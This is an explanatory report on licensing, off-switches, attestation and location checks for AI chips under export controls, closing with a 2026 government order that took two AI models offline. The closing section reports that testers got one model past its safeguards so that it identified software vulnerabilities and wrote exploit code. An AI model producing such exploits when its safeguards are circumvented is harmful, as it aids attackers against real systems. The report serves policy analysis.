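*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the whole process for a version of this licensing that manufacturers could add to existing chips with only a firmware update. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device.

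1. The owner sends the regulator each chip's identification number, and perhaps its location and purpose. An email would be enough.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its secret key. The licence names the chip, has its own serial number, and sets how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces a chip's work.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice or on two chips.
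4. The chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to its meter and starts work. The meter then counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another stored licence. If it has none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days.

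The owner loses any licensed use left on the meter whenever the chip is switched off, because saving the balance would require memory that the owner could not rewrite. An owner who restarts a chip for maintenance therefore needs a spare licence ready.

The hardware may also limit how short the licences can be. A secure way to record a used licence is to burn an on-chip fuse that nobody can reset, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If a chip had 100 and each licence burned one, 30-day licences could keep it running for about eight years, but daily licences would use up the fuses in little more than three months. Restarts would shorten both periods, because each one would burn another fuse.

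### Where the designs differ

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and any licence the rules required was current. The manufacturer or a regulator could renew the licence.

Petrie would rather not leave this decision to manufacturers, who might approve too many customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. Manufacturers could also be too strict, because they would have a commercial reason to refuse some licences. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware controls could help chip companies enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia's terms, for example, don't allow customers to build AI training clusters from its cheaper gaming chips.

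RAND, an American research organisation, published its own version, called offline licensing, in January 2024. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the scheme needs a licence, a meter, and a throttle that takes effect when the licence runs out. The meter could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or data transfers. The throttle could shut the chip down or restrict just one function, such as moving data to memory. Ansari reports that RAND's chips would drop to 1% of their normal performance. A day's work would then take more than three months. For most owners that would be as bad as a shutdown, though they might still be able to save their data and find out what went wrong.

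*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes FlexHEG, a proposal that puts the controls outside the AI chip. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and everything else, and a tamper-proof enclosure would seal both inside. The processor could see all the data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, and could enforce detailed rules about what the chip does.

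FlexHEG devices could also stop working if they don't receive an update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes as workable a configuration in which a group of major states would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a device without a newer version would lock. If the states couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old version, so that one state couldn't lock every device by withholding its signature.

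*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a fifth design, which scatters thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop performing it without a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

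| Design | What checks the licence | Who could renew it | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | A security module on the chip | The manufacturer or a regulator | The module blocks the chip |
| RAND, January 2024 | Licence checks and a meter on the chip | A licence provider | Performance falls to 1% |
| Petrie, 2024 | The chip's existing firmware | One or more regulators | The chip halts |
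| FlexHEG, 2025 | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | One or more states | The device locks |
| Petrie, 2025 | Thousands of blocks within the chip | Left open, perhaps a regulator or several countries | Each block stops its own function |

Scattering the blocks makes cheating much harder, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. But it could make the chip less reliable for an honest owner, who needs nearly all of them to work. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting a valid licence at each renewal. About 1% of chips would then have at least one block fail each time, or about 30 chips in a cluster of 3,000. A second attempt might clear many of these failures. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects manufacturers to control the problem with the testing methods they already use for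 other parts of a chip.

### Sending an order or withholding a renewal

A regulator could stop a chip by sending it an order to shut down (active revocation) or by declining to issue its next licence (non-renewal). All five designs rely mainly on non-renewal. Petrie explains that an off signal can't be relied on, because the chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler could block the order and keep using the chip. If the chip needed a new licence every month, it would stop working when the current one expired, even if the smuggler blocked all messages.

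Honest owners can lose the use of their chips even when the regulator hasn't refused them a licence. The chip stops whenever no licence arrives, whether the regulator rejected the owner, went offline, lost its key or closed for a holiday. This means the chips fail closed, whereas active revocation fails open because a chip keeps running if the revocation message is lost.

Non-renewal is also slower, because the regulator has to wait for the current licence to run out. CNAS's working paper argues that this makes licensing predictable for owners, and says that the proposal does not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability". This is a fair description if licences last for months. But if they last a day, the issuer can stop any chip within a day, which is little different from having a remote off-switch.

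An owner would naturally protect itself by keeping spare licences. Petrie (2024) treats this as an attack, because a company with a large stock could keep running its chips after regulators decided to stop it. Regulators might therefore demand proof that an owner had used its old licences before they issued more. They would be unable to distinguish a hospital that wanted six months of security from a laboratory that planned to defy a ban.

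Petrie's 2025 design makes storing licences harder still. In its main version, each security block generates a random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so an owner can't collect licences in advance. The allowance also starts at zero every time the chip is switched on. After a power cut, every chip in the building would need new licences at once, however recently the owner had renewed them. If the data centre had also lost its network connection, the chips wouldn't run until somebody restored the connection or carried the licences in by hand.

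### An invented 10-day outage

A company owns 3,000 chips with 30-day licences. It has spread the renewals evenly, so 100 licences expire each day. The issuer then becomes unreachable for 10 days. Each chip renews only when its licence expires, and every stopped chip restarts as soon as the issuer returns.

By the end of the outage, 1,000 chips have stopped. Chips whose licences expired on the first day have lost almost 10 days of work, and those whose licences expired on the last day have lost almost none. The average loss is five days per chip, so the cluster has lost 5,000 chip-days, one-sixth of what it could have done in that time.

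A grace period lets a chip keep working for a fixed time after its licence expires. With *N* chips, licences of *T* days, an outage of *D* days and a grace period of *g* days, the loss is:

Chip-days lost = (*N* ÷ *T*) × (*D* − *g*)² ÷ 2

The formula holds when the grace period is no longer than the outage and the outage is no longer than a licence. A grace period also helps thieves, because it keeps stolen chips working for longer. If thefts are equally likely at any point in the licence, the results are as follows.

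| Grace period | Chips stopped by the end of the outage | Capacity lost during the outage | How long a stolen chip works, on average | Longest a stolen chip works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 16.7% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 3 days | 700 | 8.2% | 18 days | 33 days |
| 5 days | 500 | 4.2% | 20 days | 35 days |
| 7 days | 300 | 1.5% | 22 days | 37 days |
| 10 days | 0 | 0% | 25 days | 40 days |

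The first few days of a grace period reduce the loss most. A three-day grace period cuts the loss by about half and gives a thief only three more days of use. Extending it from seven days to 10 weakens enforcement by the same amount but reduces the loss very little.

Earlier renewal works better than a long grace period. If the company replaces each 30-day licence after 20 days, every chip always has at least 10 days left, so a 10-day outage stops none of them. A stolen chip then works for 20 days on average and 30 at most, compared with 25 and 40 under the 10-day grace period. Earlier renewal requires 50% more renewals, which seems a small burden if software handles them. Neither method helps if the chip erases its allowance when the power fails.

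The capacity figures probably understate the harm to a company training a large model, because such a job may need all its chips at once. If renewals are spread evenly, the first few expiries could interrupt it. The company could instead have all its licences expire on the same day, which would have a one in three chance of falling within the outage. The average loss of capacity would be the same, but most outages would disable no chips and the rest would stop the whole cluster.

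Petrie lists cutting the connection as a possible attack on a licensing system, and recommends licences that last for days, satellite links and, if necessary, physically delivering licences on storage devices. These precautions would work well for a large data centre with its own engineers, but a university with a few dozen chips might not have arranged any of them.

### What the Windows failure adds

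Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA), Microsoft's system for detecting pirated copies of Windows, is a useful precedent for chip licensing because it too withdrew functions from a product people had already bought. In August 2007 it failed for 19 hours and treated owners of Vista and XP as pirates, according to Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown*.

The problem came from unfinished code that relied on an encryption change the servers had not yet received. Engineers removed the code within half an hour. This fixed activation, the step in which a customer first registers a copy, and Microsoft assumed it had also fixed validation, the later check that a copy is genuine. Validation was still failing, but the company had no monitoring that would have revealed this. Staff later told some customers that the problem might last until Tuesday, although it was already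 over.

Customers lost mostly minor features, such as the Aero visual effects and optional updates. They kept their security updates and could still use their computers.

A failed chip licence check would usually leave owners with much less functionality. Designs that halt the chip would stop all its work, not just disable visual effects, so a company whose cluster stopped for 19 hours would lose 19 hours of work. Restarting a long job could add to the delay.

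One customer who commented on Microsoft's explanation asked why the company hadn't disconnected the faulty servers. Because Windows failed open, disconnecting them would have stopped the false accusations at once. This would not work with chips that fail closed, because disconnecting a faulty issuer would make more chips stop. Operators would need another remedy, such as a second issuer that could sign licences while engineers repaired the first.

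Another commenter asked for a grace period. If it applied only when the issuer failed to respond, it would not help an owner whom the issuer had wrongly rejected. Extending it to explicit refusals would have covered the entire Windows failure, but it would also give smugglers the same extra days.

### Stolen, lost and shared keys

A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could defeat the system by issuing unlimited licences, but could not turn off anyone's chips, because a licence in these designs can only grant use. Non-renewal is safer in this respect than active revocation, in which a thief who stole the key for signing shutdown orders could disable chips everywhere.

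Someone who gained control of the issuer's systems could still block renewals. The nearest precedent for such a lockout is the sabotage at the Austin car dealership, but those cars stopped on command. Licensed chips would stop gradually as their licences ran out, so a regulator would have some time to notice if licences were monthly, but almost none if they were daily.

Owners could also suffer from the response to a theft of the signing key. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit itself so that nobody can change it by accident or on purpose. This also prevents the regulator from giving existing chips a new key. The same problem would arise if somebody broke the signature method. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, and several kinds of security block that don't all depend on the same cryptography. In the firmware version, the manufacturer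 could replace the key with an update.

Losing the signing key could be worse than having it stolen. If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy, nobody could renew the chips' licences and the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations, although each additional copy is another that could be stolen.

Requiring several signatures reduces the danger of theft but makes it easier for a renewal to fail. Suppose three regulators each hold a key and that in any month each has a 1% chance of being unable to sign and a 1% chance of having its key stolen. If these events are independent, the chances are:

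| Signatures needed | Chance that an owner can't renew | Chance that thieves can forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Requiring approval from two of three governments is the obvious compromise, and Petrie's 2024 paper gives two-thirds of approved regulators as an example. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, which would be the best rule for honest owners but the worst if a thief obtained a key. It is also doubtful that governments would fail or refuse independently. Three could all fail together if they use the same software, or all refuse together if they belong to the same alliance.

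### Updates that owners cannot put off

Several of these designs would stop owners from putting off an update they distrust until others have tried it, which they can do with ordinary software. In CNAS's architecture, the security module would force users to install a repaired version when someone found a weakness. FlexHEG devices would lock if their owners waited too long to update.

Owners might also be unable to undo a faulty firmware update. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and that number can only rise, so that smugglers can't install old firmware without the licensing check. If a faulty update raises the number, the owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release another update, whereas a developer whose open-weight model has collapsed can reload the original file.

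Regular updates do benefit honest owners, because an unrepaired chip may be vulnerable to people who want to steal their data or models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions expire after about a month, so that developers can correct early mistakes quickly. But this would give owners little time to test each version when it was most likely to contain mistakes. It would help to release each update to a few willing customers before making it compulsory for the rest.

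Ansari describes FlexHEG designs that permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if they detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a false alarm, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 10 chips a year. Petrie's 2024 paper describes a milder response to suspicious meter readings, in which the chip discards the rest of its current licence. That seems better for signals that could easily have an innocent cause, since an honest owner can replace a licence.

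### When the issuer decides to refuse

The issuer may also withhold licences deliberately. Petrie (2024) proposes that regulators could do this to many owners at once if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an advanced AI system. Most of those owners would have had nothing to do with that system, which would put them in the same position as the ordinary customers in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case.

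Foreign owners also face the risk that the issuer may answer to a rival government. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative for this reason, and expects many states to reject a system that concentrates so much leverage in one place. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in voting systems, where a large majority could pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country. They also advise against letting one group of countries build the guarantee processor for another group's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

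Their alternative is to put two processors in each device, one from each side, and to lock the device if the two disagree. This protects against a hidden flaw in either processor, but an accidental fault in either one could also stop the chip.

### What exists and what does not

Chips that check signatures are common. The H100 will not start with firmware that Nvidia has not signed, and it rejects versions that are too old. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 has the most important features needed for licensing, but could not tell whether it has enough secure memory to record used licences.

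Companies already use licences to control what chips can do. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions. This shows that the technology can work commercially, but it provides little evidence of how owners would manage with a chip that stops, because customers who don't buy a licence still have a working processor. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. Petrie thinks this was probably harder to build than a simple licence because the chip had to recognise a particular kind of work.

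The complete systems do not exist. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a developer could build a trial version in three months and a sturdier one in six. CNAS expected properly hardened chips to take from 18 months to four years of work by leading firms, and Ansari cites an estimate of a further four years before enough of them were in use. Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, were:

- Checking licences with security features that chips already have is a near-term possibility. A version that could resist a government with physical access to the chip needs more research and development.
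- Built-in off-switches and remote disablement also need research and development.
- A system in which several parties must approve a large training run cryptographically is speculative, with no prototype.

The firmware design is the quickest version to introduce and the easiest to defeat. Petrie acknowledges that someone with the right equipment could attack it physically, though doing so reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult. In the early years, a well-funded smuggler might therefore get round the system while honest companies dealt with its renewals, updates and outages. The system could still be worthwhile if it stopped most smuggling, but its designers would have good reason to start with long licences and grace periods, and to shorten them only once the issuer had proved reliable.

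### Licences for particular models

A licence could in principle cover a particular model as well as the chip. Petrie suggests that future work could explore chips that run only the model weights or tasks named in their licences. Published work has developed this idea little further.

A licence for a single model would be narrower than one for the whole chip. If a regulator withdrew approval for one dangerous model, the owner could still use the hardware for everything else. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a company that fine-tuned its model every week might need a new approval each time, unless the licence somehow covered later versions. A licence for the whole chip would not interfere with fine-tuning.

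Permanent approval could also protect users. Aarne and Petrie propose that FlexHEG devices might always allow certain tasks once an authority had approved them, including running models it had confirmed to be safe. Nobody could later withdraw that permission, so a hospital could depend on an approved model even if the licence issuer disappeared. However, the authority could not stop the model if it later proved dangerous.

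## Proving what a chip is running and where it is

Before a regulator renews a chip's licence, it may want to know what the chip is running and which country it is in. Remote attestation and location verification rely on evidence from the chip rather than the owner's report, because a smuggler would lie. Neither check switches anything off by itself, but somebody may act on a failed check, and legitimate users' chips sometimes fail them.

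### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware that lets a distant party check what the hardware is and what software it runs. So far it is used mainly in cloud computing, where customers send data to machines they don't control. Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer it with trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas meant to protect a customer's data and programs even from whoever runs the server. A typical check has four steps.

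1. The party making the check, called the verifier, sends the machine a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The hardware measures the software as it loads. It computes a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The chip puts the nonce and the measurement into a report and signs it with a secret key that should never leave the hardware.
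4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the manufacturer has not revoked it. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent and that the measurement matches approved software.

Without the nonce, an owner could save a good report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send the old report on Friday.

If the key is still secret and the hardware works as designed, a valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software and answered recently. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws or show who is using it.

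Identifying the software does not reveal the user's purpose. A hospital and a weapons laboratory can run the same version of a program with the same open-weight model, and their measurements will match. A verifier could also require a hash of the model's weights, but this would only show which model was running. Learning the purpose would require reading the prompts and answers, which trusted execution environments are supposed to keep private.

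Monitoring the machine's behaviour doesn't solve this either. Ansari describes classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier could only tell AI training apart from other work, such as climate simulation, and could not identify which training runs are dangerous.

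A rule that only approved software may run would also block people from running unusual but harmless software. A researcher who fixes one line of a program changes its hash, and the new version will fail the check until the verifier approves it.

### Using the speed of light to measure distance

A verifier can learn something about a chip's location by timing its signed answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick answer can't have come from far away. If a server in a known place sends a challenge and receives the answer after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* is at most:

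d = c × t / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and dividing by two allows for the journey there and back. A 10 ms round trip gives 300 × 10 / 2, or 1,500 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. An answer within 10 ms proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, so it can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,500 km. An answer that takes more than about 14.7 ms doesn't rule out the mainland.

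Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum. A verifier who assumed that the signal travelled only through fibre could reduce the limit from 1,500 km to about 1,000 km, but a radio link might be faster, which would make the lower limit unreliable. Using several servers is safer, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

A dishonest owner can't make a distant chip look nearer as long as the chip's key stays secret. The chip can't sign the challenge before it arrives, because the nonce is unpredictable. A machine near the server can't sign in its place without the key, and forwarding the challenge to the real chip takes extra time. Delay can only make a chip look farther away. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to its maximum possible distance, so if the Kuala Lumpur chip waits 10 ms before replying, that maximum grows by 1,500 km. But if somebody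 copies the key, a machine close to the server can answer for a chip anywhere in the world.

Because of this asymmetry, a verifier can let owners retry without helping smugglers. One fast answer is enough to pass, however many slow ones came before it. If congestion randomly makes 70% of the answers from an honest owner's chip too slow, the chance of failing all 20 attempts is only about 0.08%. A chip in China will fail every time. A grace period on a chip licence is less selective because it gives honest owners and thieves the same extra days. Retries don't help if the delay is permanent, for instance because a network company sends the traffic through a distant city.

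### Dishonest machines that pass and honest machines that fail

Both checks can pass a machine that misreports its software or location, usually because somebody has stolen a key or found a flaw in approved firmware. They can also reject a machine that reports accurately, for reasons unrelated to smuggling or misuse.

| Cause | Result of the check | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The network is slow | The chip could be too far away | Try again or use a nearer server |
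| The firmware is old | The measurement is no longer approved | Install the update |
| The software is new or modified | The measurement is not yet approved | Ask the verifier to approve it |
| The manufacturer has revoked the key | The signature is not accepted | Obtain a new key or replace the chip |
| A smuggler has moved the chip | The chip could be too far away | Nothing, unless the smuggler also has the key |

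A location check can fail because the network is slow or because the chip was smuggled, so a failure doesn't prove that the chip has moved. Anyone who can disrupt the connection can also make a chip fail the check when it hasn't moved.

Insisting on the newest firmware makes known flaws harder to exploit, but it also fails every honest owner who has not updated yet.

### Attestation keys taken from protected hardware

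All of this depends on the key staying inside the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted such keys. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker needs physical access to the server, but the equipment costs under $1,000, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Some of the stolen attestation keys came from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' systems still treated as trustworthy.

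*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that the attack took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an Intel report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with a list of approved software would have rejected this report. But an attacker who can forge a report can presumably fill in the approved measurements, leaving the verifier no sign of the forgery.

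The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips and run AI work without it. The keys came from Intel and AMD processors, on which that protection partly relies, so the attack doesn't show that anyone can forge a location check signed inside an Nvidia chip.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but they regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are meant to resist. Neither company plans a fix, as SC Media also reported. According to the forum post, Intel can't repair its memory encryption by updating the processor's built-in code.

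The manufacturers' position is more reasonable for cloud computing than for export controls. A cloud customer may trust a large provider not to attach equipment to its own servers. A smuggler has physical access to the hardware and a strong motive to tamper with it, so export enforcement has to withstand an attack that the manufacturers exclude.

TEE.fail was one of at least two attacks on memory traffic in 2025. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on assuring customers that their protected programs are running in a data centre, cites another, WireTap, which broke Intel's SGX technology on servers. Some attacks don't need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of this protection, cites a 2026 attack that used only software to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys.

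Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspections do, because absolute protection is unrealistic. This also seems better for honest owners, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can look for an innocent explanation before acting, while a chip that disables itself when its seal breaks leaves no time for that.

### When revocation shuts out honest owners

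If a manufacturer learns that someone has copied a chip's key, it can revoke the key so that verifiers reject anything signed with it. The rightful owner's chip then fails verification too, because verifiers can't tell its signatures from the thief's. The owner may not know about the theft, particularly if it happened before they bought the chip or while it was in someone else's data centre.

Some chips derive a new key from each firmware version, so an honest owner can replace a compromised key by updating the firmware. This doesn't work if an attacker has the underlying secret, as in the software attack on AMD's processors, because the attacker can derive the new key too. The manufacturer can then either continue to trust a key that an attacker may have or reject a chip that may belong to an honest owner.

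Revoking a firmware version affects many more people. For example, 100,000 chips might run a version with a serious flaw that attackers have exploited on 50 of them. The manufacturer releases a repaired version and stops accepting the old one a month later. If owners have updated 95% of the chips by then, 5,000 will fail the next check, and at least 4,950 of these will belong to honest owners. Some may be partway through a long training run, and others may need to retest a medical system before changing the firmware it runs on.

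The revocation may still be justified, since attackers could otherwise keep using the flaw to forge reports. But a failed check would be very weak evidence against any particular owner. It would make sense to give owners a warning and a deadline, and to treat a report that shows an old version differently from one that shows tampering.

Updating can't help when the flaw is in the hardware. According to the forum post, TEE.fail affects every Intel server processor with the relevant protection, starting with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable. A verifier that rejected all of these processors would exclude every owner to stop the few who had attacked theirs, but one that accepted them all could not rule out forged reports. Revoking individual keys would be more precise, but someone would first have to discover which keys the attackers had copied.

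### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a US bill meant to detect the smuggling of AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In a statement from the committee, supporters said the bill would make American chips harder to steal and would deny adversaries access to computing power.

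In early December 2026, the bill was not yet law but was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the details could still change.

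A detailed version from the summer is available in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed adding the measure to the House defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The text lists several acceptable kinds:

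- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- timed location checks with a trusted server
- other methods that the Secretary judges good enough

The company "attestations" in the text are declarations by people, not signed reports from hardware, so a company could comply without remote attestation in the technical sense. The text also doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical changes to chips or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

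The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections would give smugglers time to hide evidence unless the inspections were random or came with very little notice. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also considers the deadlines far too long. Random visits would be harder to evade, but they would disrupt an honest data centre more than a timed check that takes a fraction of a second.

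Legitimate owners would lose some privacy under any of these options. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply that information. The June text says this may conflict with other countries' privacy laws and directs the Secretary to allow some flexibility.

### Failed checks and off-switches in the bill

Under the June text, the final rules may require a report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The rules would have to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

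An invented example shows how much this allowance could matter. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 500,000 exported chips, and all the diverted chips fail their checks. If 1% of the other chips also fail because of network or software faults, there will be 5,990 failures, and only about 17% will involve smuggling. If honest owners then fix 95% of their failures before reporting is due, about 1,250 will remain, and 80% of those will involve smuggling. The delay gives smugglers more time, but it prevents thousands of false reports.

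The text states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would mean stopping or limiting a chip outside a permitted area. The statement also covers any stronger mechanisms the Secretary might introduce after later reviews.

However, this would not stop a manufacturer from voluntarily adding an off-switch. The text also preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under existing export-control law, so it does not guarantee that the government could never demand one. A company that broke the new rules could face the penalties in that law, but the bill does not make those penalties depend on the chip switching itself off.

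### The industry's objection and Nvidia's own tool

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text softened this somewhat by tying the duty to the Commerce Department's recommendations, which must be technically feasible and cost-effective.

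Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so this is one supporter's account of private conversations.

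Nvidia's later actions make the account more plausible. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some customers to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the requirement covers neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

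This is evidence against the claim that location tracking may be infeasible, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it is untested. A tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against an owner who tries to fake a chip's location, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Its reliability for honest customers matters just as much. A neocloud in an area with poor connections could repeatedly fail location checks, and its customers might leave if they thought the chips were stolen.

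### Could a failed check shut down a chip?

Remote attestation can stop a program without shutting down the chip. For example, a company might send its model's decryption key only to machines that pass the check. The model won't run on a machine that fails, but the owner can still use the chip for something else. The chip would stop altogether only if its firmware or a licensing system required it to pass the check to operate.

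The June version of the Chip Security Act makes no such connection. A failure could lead to a report, an investigation and perhaps legal action, but people would take each of these steps. Nvidia's announced requirement for neoclouds likewise provides for audits, not shutdown. A contract or software update could add harsher consequences, though the announcement includes no such plan.

According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to go further with a 2027 bill that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips and check the licence before a chip could connect. The proposal has no published text yet, so it isn't known what would happen to a chip that failed the check or how soon its owner could try again. If the licence depended on a location check, a slow network could prevent an honest owner's chip from connecting, whereas under the June text it would only lead to a report.

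## When a government or supplier controls access

Chip licences are still a proposal, but a government has already taken two AI models out of use by requiring a licence for access to them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, prompted by a report that testers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer worldwide, including those who had never tried to get past the safeguards.

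### From a test report to a worldwide shutdown

The report came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

How the report reached the government is less certain. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon, who said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) also cites a source for Jassy's involvement, though Amazon would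 not confirm it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials.

Jassy's role is therefore well sourced but not officially confirmed, and the government disputes how much it mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

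Accounts of 12 June also differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

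The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. The restriction therefore covered many of Anthropic's engineers.

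### What the order required and what compliance caused

Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans at home. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company did this to be sure of complying. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

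| Who was affected | What the letter required | What happened on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Customers outside the United States | A licence before they could have access | They lost both models |
| Foreign nationals inside the United States | A licence before they could have access | They lost both models |
| US citizens and permanent residents at home | Nothing | They lost both models |
| Users of Anthropic's other models | Nothing | They kept access |

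The total shutdown was still close to what officials had asked for earlier that day. The published accounts don't show whether the officials expected the narrower letter to have the same effect.

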